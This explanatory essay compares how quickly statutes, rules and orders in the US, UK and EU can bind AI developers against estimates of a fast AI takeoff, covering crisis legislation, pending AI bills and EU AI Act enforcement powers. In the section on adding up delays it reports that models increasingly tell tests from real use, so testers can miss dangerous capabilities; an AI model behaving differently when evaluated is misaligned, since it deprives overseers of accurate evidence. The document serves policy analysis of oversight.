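# How Fast Law Can Change: Ordinary Lawmaking, Emergency Powers and a Fast AI Takeoff

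## What makes a law take effect, and how much time a fast takeoff allows

A new legal duty can take anywhere from a few hours to several years to become binding, depending mostly on who makes the law and what powers they already hold. A legislature starting from nothing has to draft, debate and vote on a bill, while an official who already holds an emergency power may only have to sign a letter. The slow routes are usually slow for good reasons, since debate and public comment catch mistakes and let people object. They become a problem when the thing being regulated changes faster than the procedure can be completed.

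Artificial intelligence may be such a subject. Some researchers take seriously the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which AI doing AI research drives AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks or months. Whether a law could bind anyone in time would then depend on the lengths of the legal process and the takeoff. People often underestimate how long the legal process takes, and nobody knows how long a takeoff would last.

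### Statutes, rules and orders

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, both houses of Congress must approve the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. A rule is a binding regulation that an agency, such as the Commerce Department, issues under a power given to it by statute. (An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is the counterpart of a statute, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.) An order is an instruction that binds only the company, agency or class of operators it names. For example, a rule might require every developer of a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) to report certain experiments, while an order might require one developer to switch off one model.

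Rules and orders need a statute to authorize them because the US Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, and an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The Constitution gives the president some powers directly, but they rarely include the power to command a private company. British ministers likewise need an Act of Parliament to authorize most of their regulations, and the European Commission needs an EU law.

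An order with a weak legal basis can still stay in force for a while. On August 3, 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered a new pandemic ban on evictions. The Supreme Court ended it 23 days later because the public-health statute behind the order almost certainly did not authorize it. Those 23 days could be a large part of a fast takeoff.

Governments can usually issue an order quickly because a legislature has already granted the power to do so. The export-control letter of June 2026, which led to the one-day shutdown of two AI models, drew on powers that Congress had granted years before. How fast a government can act therefore depends first on whether a statute already covers the act in question, and then on how long the paperwork takes.

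### Five dates

At least five dates matter when judging whether a new law will help. News reports tend to give only one, and it is often the wrong one for this purpose.

- **Announcement** is the day a government makes its intention public. It binds nobody, although a company may choose to act on it.
- **Adoption** is the day the text becomes final, for example when the president signs a bill or an agency head signs an order.
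- **Entry into force** is the day the text becomes law. American lawyers usually call it the effective date.
- **The compliance date** is the day on which those bound must meet a given duty. It can fall long after entry into force: the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties that begin in stages over several years.
- **Actual compliance** is the day a company really does what the law requires. It may come early, late or, if the company refuses or wins in court, never.

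A government can truthfully say it acted on any of the first four dates, but its action has no effect on a dangerous model until the fifth.

### Adding up the delay

The total delay runs from the triggering event to actual compliance:

total delay = detection + decision + drafting + legal waiting periods + carrying out

Detection is the first step, and for AI it may be the hardest to shorten. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. They also find that existing reporting laws either cover internal research use poorly or don't specify what companies must report. Testing helps only partly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now distinguish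 tests from real use more often, so testers can miss a dangerous capability.

Even with a shorter legal procedure, the decision would still take time because officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Legal waiting periods are easier to see because they are written down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example from the Covid pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and this requirement still applied even though everyone involved wanted to move fast. It may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

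In a hypothetical case, a company's model starts running AI research on March 1 with almost no human help. An agency already has the power to order the company to disconnect the model, but the statute requires 15 days' notice.

| Stage | Days | Ends on | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | March 13 | |
| Decision | 5 | March 18 | Announcement |
| Drafting | 4 | March 22 | Adoption |
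| Legal waiting period | 15 | April 6 | Entry into force |
| Carrying out | 6 | April 12 | Actual compliance |

The order sets a compliance date of April 9, and the company misses it by three days. The total delay is 42 days. If Congress had abolished the notice period, the total would have been 27 days. If the agency had also had a finished draft ready, it would have been 23 days. Most of that remaining time is what the agency took to notice the problem and decide what to do. In practice, some stages overlap because lawyers can draft while their superiors are still deciding, so the sum slightly overstates the delay.

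### How long an intelligence explosion might last

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips need factories. They also argue from scale, since OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per day. If a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work, that output equals the daily work of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

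A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, since ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues put the contest between the two into a simple equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement then speeds up the next if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, while progress slows if r is below 1.

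The exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, are averages of the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill drew from the history of three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of advances at the present pace would take about five weeks.

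On the same numbers, the first three doublings take more than ten of the 17 months, while the last three take about two months and the ninth about two weeks. A government that waited until the acceleration was obvious would have used up most of its time.

The figure is uncertain. In two of the three research areas, the 90 percent range for r extends below 1, so the data are also compatible with no explosion. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some gains that look like better software may have come from more hardware, which would make r too high. The estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which tends to make r too low. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and add that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

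The calculation also leaves out bottlenecks. Experiments need computing power. If they need proportionally more of it as frontier models grow, the limited data available suggest that a software-only explosion cannot happen, but nobody knows whether they will. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Training runs can take three months or more, and it is not clear that any amount of skilled labour would shorten the first one, although developers can keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

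A second estimate, with a slightly different starting point, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that going from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years if the leading lab goes at full speed and no regulator intervenes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) builds an economic model on the group's judgments. In the paper's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and the AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start would on the same hardware. Here too, capability rises slowly at first and quickly at the end.

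The two figures of about a year and a half measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean they agree. The 17 months run from the full automation of AI research until progress is ten times faster, whatever the AI can do by then. The 1.5 years run from automated coding to a particular level of ability, and are based on forecasters' judgment rather than on measured parameters. Both are also a little slower than a fast takeoff in the strict sense of weeks or months, though each includes a late stretch that would qualify.

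MacAskill considers a longer period and expects AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. His forecast covers all technology, including fields where slow experiments limit progress, so it is compatible with AI capability itself rising much faster. Bengio and colleagues give the least definite forecast. In February 2026 they judged it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its current rate or, if AI began to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically.

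### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work inside the leading labs. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code was over 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

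AI can write code without making AI research progress faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI had automated some components of the research with humans still involved.

Within two months the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took a different tone. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

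The two statements can both be true, because AI may speed up many steps while the whole process still waits for people. The figures from the October report are consistent with this. AI wrote over 75 percent of production code, but around 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The situation may also have changed between the assessment and the interview. But Kavukcuoglu's remark, as reported by The News International, includes no measurement, and a company that plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in a year has other ways to release models faster. The October finding is stronger evidence about the period it covers, but weak evidence about the following spring.

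Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the industry as a whole. They thought the productivity gains from automation were still too small to set off an explosion, though the gains from newer systems were probably getting close. If AI progress takes off, they expect it to outpace normal policymaking, and they want governments to prepare measures beforehand.

### Three time budgets

Because estimates of takeoff speed are so uncertain, it is more useful to test each legal route against several deadlines than to plan around one speed. The deadlines used here are two weeks, three months and one year. They are test cases, not forecasts, and the evidence doesn't show that any of them is the likely length of a takeoff.

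The three periods correspond to recognisable situations. Two weeks is about the length of the ninth doubling in the calculation above, so it represents a government that notices the takeoff late. An entire takeoff would be hard to fit into two weeks if every new generation of models needed a new training run. Three months is roughly the length of one such run, from a company's decision to train a successor to the day it has one. One year is somewhat shorter than the year and a half that the AI Futures Project allows, and represents a government that notices the takeoff near the beginning.

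At ten times today's pace, AI would make about five months of present-day progress in two weeks, two and a half years of it in three months, and a decade of it in one year. A measure that takes effect just within the time available may therefore apply to systems very different from those its drafters had in mind.

Each budget covers the time from the triggering event, even if no one in government has noticed it yet, to actual compliance. The hypothetical order takes 42 days, so it misses the two-week budget by four weeks but meets the three-month budget with more than a month to spare. It meets the three-month budget only because the agency already had the power to issue the order.

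## Passing a new statute

If the agency in the hypothetical case had lacked the power to disconnect the model, it would have had to wait for a new statute, and legislatures rarely pass one in three months.

### When existing powers run out

In the United States, new licensing systems, penalties, regulators and spending nearly always require a new statute. A licensing system makes a lawful activity unlawful for anyone who lacks permission. An agency cannot impose such a restriction, or create a new fine or crime, on its own authority.

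A cabinet secretary can open a new office inside a department, but the office gets only the powers the department already has. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, belongs to an institute that does not regulate anyone. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a bill that would take CAISI out of the institute and let it license the auditors of AI companies.

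Spending often requires two statutes. The same bill would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, but an authorization alone doesn't provide the money. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, which Congress usually makes in a separate act.

Officials sometimes rely on an old statute in place of a new one. Bullock calls the June 2026 export-control action a de facto licensing regime and considers its legal basis open to question, because Congress did not design export-control powers for anything like frontier AI. Officials who rely on an old statute are also limited to the powers it grants.

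### From bill to signature

Congress can pass a bill within days when nobody objects. Usually it takes months or years, and only a few percent of introduced bills become law.

Much of the time needed to pass a statute goes by before there is a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat to co-sponsor an AI bill, according to Bullock. Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. The committee's chair largely decides which bills get that far.

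After a bill leaves committee, it waits for the majority's leaders to schedule a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The House can hold a vote within a day or two once its leaders want one, so the delay depends more on their priorities than on House procedure.

The Senate is harder to hurry. Opponents can keep a debate going until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, and no party has held 60 seats since 2010. Even a lone senator can delay a bill by about a week. If the majority leader files a motion to end debate on a Monday, the Senate votes on it on Wednesday, and the rules then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. The leader may have to do this twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. In that case, even if the Senate works through the weekend, the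 final vote can't come before Sunday. Senators can skip all these steps by unanimous consent, so an urgent bill can pass in a day if no one objects.

Certain budget bills need only a simple majority to pass, so lawmakers are tempted to add other measures to them. In 2025, a budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

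If the two chambers pass different texts, they can appoint negotiators or send amendments back and forth, and every change needs another vote. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill.

Bills pending in December 2026 also face a close deadline, because every unfinished bill lapses when a Congress ends, and the present one ends on January 3, 2027. After that, sponsors must reintroduce their bills and start over.

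### Statutes passed in a crisis

Legislatures have moved much faster in emergencies. The table shows the number of days from the triggering event to the president's signature or, in the United Kingdom, to royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act.

| Statute | Triggering event | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force (US) | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | September 18, 2001 | 7 |
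| USA PATRIOT Act (US) | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 45 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, the bank rescue (US) | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 18 |
| CARES Act, pandemic relief (US) | WHO calls Covid-19 a pandemic, March 11, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 16 |
| Coronavirus Act 2020 (UK) | WHO calls Covid-19 a pandemic, March 11, 2020 | March 25, 2020 | 14 |
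| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 (UK) | British Steel announces plans to close its blast furnaces, March 27, 2025 | April 12, 2025 | 16 |

The counts depend on where they start. Counting from the first confirmed US Covid case, in January 2020, would give the CARES Act more than nine weeks instead of 16 days. The steel Act went from introduction to royal assent in a single day, a Saturday for which the government had recalled Parliament. The table starts each count at an event that nobody could miss, but an acceleration of AI research inside a company might not produce such an event until late.

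The bank rescue shows how a visible event can speed up legislation. The House rejected the plan on September 29, 2008, and the Dow Jones index fell by 777 points the same day. Four days later the House passed an amended version. Members who had voted no and their constituents could see the damage that rejecting the plan might do. An equally quick and public warning about AI is hard to think of, and a company whose models improved sharply would probably see its share price rise.

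Most of the texts were also partly prepared in advance. The PATRIOT Act included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury officials had written a plan for rescuing the banks. British officials already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, which they adapted for the coronavirus. The CARES Act is a partial exception. Senators negotiated most of it in about a week, but it sent much of its money through existing tax, loan and unemployment programmes.

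The parties also largely agreed, or at least did not block these laws. The Senate passed the force authorization by 98 to 0, the PATRIOT Act by 98 to 1 and the CARES Act by 96 to 0. The House of Commons passed both British Acts without a formal vote on the bill as a whole. Even the bank rescue, the most contested of the six, won 74 votes in the Senate.

None of the six had to build a regulator, because they gave money or powers to existing bodies such as the armed forces, the FBI and the Treasury. New agencies took longer, even after September 11. Congress needed 69 days to create the Transportation Security Administration, and then gave it a year to put federal screeners in the airports. The act creating the Department of Homeland Security came 440 days after the attacks. Bullock argues that building the expertise to regulate advanced AI "cannot realistically be done in a matter of days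 or even months", and these cases support that view. An emergency statute could order an existing agency to stop a training run, but it could not give the agency staff who understand training runs.

Speed led to flaws in the wording. The central sentence of the force authorization was only 60 words long, and presidents relied on it for two decades, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. Lawmakers can limit such damage with an expiry date, as they did for several surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act and most of the Coronavirus Act.

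The six statutes are a biased sample because they all passed. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later 54 senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the measure failed because it needed 60 votes. The shooting was as visible as any event in the table, and a text was ready, but the parties did not agree.

### The AI bills in Congress

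AI policy has also had alarming events. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement motivated her to join Obernolte's effort.

The two released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A discussion draft is circulated for comment and has no formal standing in Congress. This one would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, which lawyers call preemption.

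Bullock called the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Its two sponsors were fairly junior, and neither seemed to have the backing of party leaders. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework proposed so far, but opposed passing it as written because courts would probably read its ban on state laws broadly. Bullock expected most of the AI safety community to change sides or stay neutral if the ban removed only the state safety laws that the federal system would replace.

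The sponsors responded on July 23, seven weeks after the draft, by introducing the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. The bill kept the draft's Commerce Department provisions and narrowed the preemption. It also cut the deadline for reporting most serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added an emergency power to suspend a dangerous model.

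Within a week, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan had collected praise for the bill in *What They're Saying*. In it, Bullock calls the bill by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced in any jurisdiction, but also says that passing such legislation "still seems like a pretty heavy lift". That doubt deserves some weight because an office gathering endorsements had no reason to include it.

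So far the doubt has proved right. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. A month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said that a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar appeared to be a long way from a deal. Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority and controls the chamber's calendar, but that had not been enough to secure agreement. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would force a bill through in the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

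On December 4 Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Trahan has since revised, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft, from two Democrats and a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

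All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 134 days after Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act and 30 days before all pending bills lapse. The SAFE AI Act has barely started. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

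In June the leading proposal would have blocked all state laws aimed at model development. By December none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The change removes safety advocates' main objection, but it may also cost votes, since preemption was what Obernolte and some other Republicans had wanted from a federal law.

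Congress would therefore enter an AI emergency with detailed bills already drafted, which it did not have in 2025. If a disaster led members to agree on one of them, a president could, judging by the crisis statutes, sign it two to six weeks after the disaster. That estimate assumes that everybody recognises the disaster and interprets it in the same way. Members who disagree about whether the danger lies in the models, the companies or the government's own use of AI might disagree just as much after an accident.

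### California and New York

States have moved faster. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it on September 29, and its duties began on January 1, 2026, about 12 months after introduction. Wiener added the publishing and reporting requirements only in July, so they took effect less than six months after entering the bill.

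But Wiener had introduced an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed their report. Almost 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the date SB 53's first duties took effect.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, and the legislature passed it three months later, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating amendments. Its first duties begin on January 1, 2027, about 22 months after the bill was introduced.

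Neither state has a 60-vote rule like the U.S. Senate's, and Democrats controlled both legislatures and both governorships. The laws are also modest. Bullock points out that a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework with little substance, as xAI did, and that states cannot match the federal government's capacity for complex regulation. A stricter law might well have taken longer or met another veto.

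However, these state laws have shortened the work of writing federal ones. Some of the transparency provisions in the Great American AI Act repeat SB 53 almost word for word. Congress can use a state statute as a draft for a federal one, even if the federal statute later replaces it.

### The British cyber bill

The British government faces fewer obstacles. A bill goes through several stages in the House of Commons and again in the House of Lords, but it needs only a simple majority throughout, and a government with a Commons majority largely controls the timetable in the Commons. Parliament passed the steel Act in a day, while the less urgent Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has moved more slowly.

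The bill would extend security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. They would have to send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would cover some of the infrastructure that AI runs on, though it is not an AI law. In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment on AI-related incidents, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand how they occur and prevent a repeat.

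The official record, in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), gives the main dates:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Introduction in the Commons | November 12, 2025 |
| First main debate (second reading) | January 6, 2026 |
| End of Commons committee | February 24, 2026 |
| Remaining Commons stages | June 16, 2026 |
| Introduction in the Lords | June 17, 2026 |
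| First main debate in the Lords | July 14, 2026 |
| Start of Lords committee | September 1, 2026 |

The Commons had the bill for 216 days and debated it on about six of them. The longest gap, 112 days, came between the end of the committee stage and the remaining Commons stages. The parliamentary session ended during that gap, and the government had to carry the bill over into the next session.

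The bill spent most of the summer and autumn in the Lords. In October the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that pose cyber threats (Martin, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). On November 24 the Commons rejected one of the Lords' changes, Amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The bill returns to the Lords on December 7, 390 days after its introduction, and the two Houses may have to send it back and forth again before they agree on a text.

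The 390 days don't include the bill's development, which Martin puts at more than five years. A Lords committee complained in November that the government's legislative programme was not keeping pace with the threats, which the committee described as potentially catastrophic. The contrast with the steel Act suggests that British ministers can pass a short statute almost at once if they put everything else aside, but that a complicated one has to wait its turn like any other bill.

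### After the signature

Most of the cyber duties will take effect some time after royal assent. The government plans to phase them in and to consult on technical thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). It must also put further regulations through Parliament to fill in the details. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, expects consultations in late 2026 or 2027 and the whole system to be in force by 2028-29, about three years after the bill's introduction. NCC Group sells help with compliance, so it benefits when companies prepare early, but forecasting a distant deadline hardly encourages them to do so.

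The American proposals contain similar delays. The Great American AI Act draft would have given large developers up to a year after enactment to hire a licensed auditor, because CAISI would first have had to write the licensing rules and approve some auditors.

Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the draft unchanged and the president signed it on December 31, 2026, most of its duties would begin at the end of June 2028. Chan and colleagues' equation gives 17 months for an intelligence explosion, which is one month shorter than that wait.

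Some parts of a statute can take effect sooner than others. The steel Act let ministers give orders to a steel company as soon as it became law, because those powers needed no new regulator, technical standards or licensed experts. Drafters of an AI bill could do the same for a few urgent powers and leave the auditing system for later. They would have to decide which powers an existing agency could use on the first day with its current staff.

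## Applying a statute in stages: the EU AI Act and its urgent powers

The European Union has already had to decide which duties in an AI law could start at once and which had to wait. Its AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, but almost none of it applied that day. The first bans took effect six months later, and the duties on developers of large models took effect after a year. Regulators could fine those developers only after two years, and some of the most demanding duties still do not apply.

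### Why legislators stage duties

The AI Act treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, so it must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and record-keeping. The accuracy required depends on technical standards, which European standards bodies write after the statute has passed. A company that sells this software can presume that it complies if it follows one of these official standards, but without them it has to guess how accurate the software must be.

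Regulators also need time. Each of the 27 member states has to choose its authorities, and some products must be checked by an independent testing body that a state has to approve first. Companies can't finish redesigning their products until they know what inspectors will look for. A ban on a particular use of AI depends much less on this preparation, so it can take effect early.

| Date | What happens | Years since proposal |
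|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans apply | 3.8 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2, 2026) | 6.6 |
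| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally August 2, 2027) | 7.3 |

One benefit of the long negotiation was that it gave Parliament and the member states time to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The 2021 proposal had no such chapter because the Commission wrote it 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the Act had passed within a year, it would have needed an early amendment to cover the models that now matter most.

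Some developers got extra time even for the duties on general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that developers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### The Digital Omnibus

By late 2025 the standards for high-risk systems were not ready, and the duties that relied on them were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone those duties. They would apply as scheduled unless the amendment took effect first.

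| Step | Date | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | November 19, 2025 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts its amendments | March 26, 2026 | 127 |
| Provisional agreement | May 7, 2026 | 169 |
| Final adoption | June 29, 2026 | 222 |
| Publication | July 24, 2026 | 247 |
| Entry into force | July 27, 2026 | 250 |

The law took effect six days before the deadline. Almost a third of the 250 days came after the negotiators had settled the substance. In those 81 days the institutions prepared the text in 24 languages, voted on it formally, signed it and published it. They saved some time at the end by having the law take effect three days after publication instead of the usual 20.

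The EU can pass an ordinary law faster than that. In 2025 it took 50 days to pass a directive postponing companies' sustainability reporting duties, but that directive did little except change dates. The Digital Omnibus gave negotiators more to disagree about because it also rewrote rules on machinery, personal data, small companies and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

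The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and testing arrangements. The law firm Cooley points out that companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks.

The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates help companies plan, but the duties can't start sooner if the standards arrive early. If the standards are late again, the EU may need another amendment.

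Critics objected that the delay would leave people unprotected. The EU's data protection authorities warned in January 2026 that postponing the high-risk duties could harm fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly. Civil-society groups saw the Commission's wider digital package as a retreat from protections that the EU had just adopted. It is also odd for a regulator to justify a delay by citing missing standards that it had itself requested in 2023.

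Some products will remain exempt after the postponement ends. As Cuatrecasas explains, if a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028. Frontier models change too often to benefit much from such a rule, but a hiring tool might stay exempt for years.

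One part of the Omnibus moved in the other direction. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people on a large scale. The Commission's proposal had not included a ban on AI systems that produce such images without consent, but in March both Parliament and the Council added one. The ban took effect on December 2, about 11 months after the scandal. That is quick for an EU statute, and was possible partly because a suitable bill was already being negotiated.

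### What the Commission can do to a model

The Omnibus did not change when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began. From August 2, 2026, the AI Office could compel answers from developers. Until then, developers had a legal duty but faced no EU fine for breaching it.

The AI Office's simplest power is to request information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, which was 22 days after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

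The office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do it, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a serious risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lets inspectors ask for the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Inspectors may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and require the company to switch off logs that would show what the inspectors looked at. The Commission sets the deadline for access in each case, with no fixed minimum. It can appoint members of its scientific panel directly, so it need not spend weeks recruiting experts.

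Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, but doesn't have to. If the developer offers during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power was to impose fines. The wording of Article 93 contradicts the first claim. The second is closer to the truth, because the Commission has no switch to turn off. If a company refuses to withdraw a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet that would be more than €9 billion, by the estimate of Christoph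 (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

A fine of that size should persuade most companies, but it takes a long time to impose. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. (Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* gives the draft's figure as 14 days.) The company can also ask to see the file. The reply period is a small part of the process. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine almost two years later.

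The AI Office is also short of people. The unit that holds the new powers had 36 staff when those powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the EU's technology chief promised more capacity to evaluate models, aiming to have it operational by 2027. Until then, an urgent evaluation would depend on a few specialists who also have to read 30 companies' answers.

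The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the office's technical dialogues with companies as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. This is sensible for ordinary supervision, since engineers explain more when they are not preparing for a lawsuit. In a fast takeoff, however, the dialogue could use up the time that the formal powers were meant to save.

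### Interim measures

The Commission's quickest power over a model is in the same procedural regulation, which it adopted on July 20, 2026, and which entered into force on August 10. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. For instance, the Commission can stop a developer from making a model available on the market.

The Commission has to show both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and a prima facie infringement, meaning that on a first look the company appears to have broken the Act. In practice the two may often occur together, because developers of the most advanced models have a broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a model that is about to cause serious harm suggests that its developer did this badly.

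The regulation sets no waiting period for an interim order. Companies have a general right under EU law to be heard before a decision that harms them, but in an urgent case the Commission can set a short deadline for their response. It did so in April 2024, when it threatened to suspend a TikTok feature that rewarded users for watching videos. It gave TikTok two days to respond, and on the second day the company voluntarily suspended the feature.

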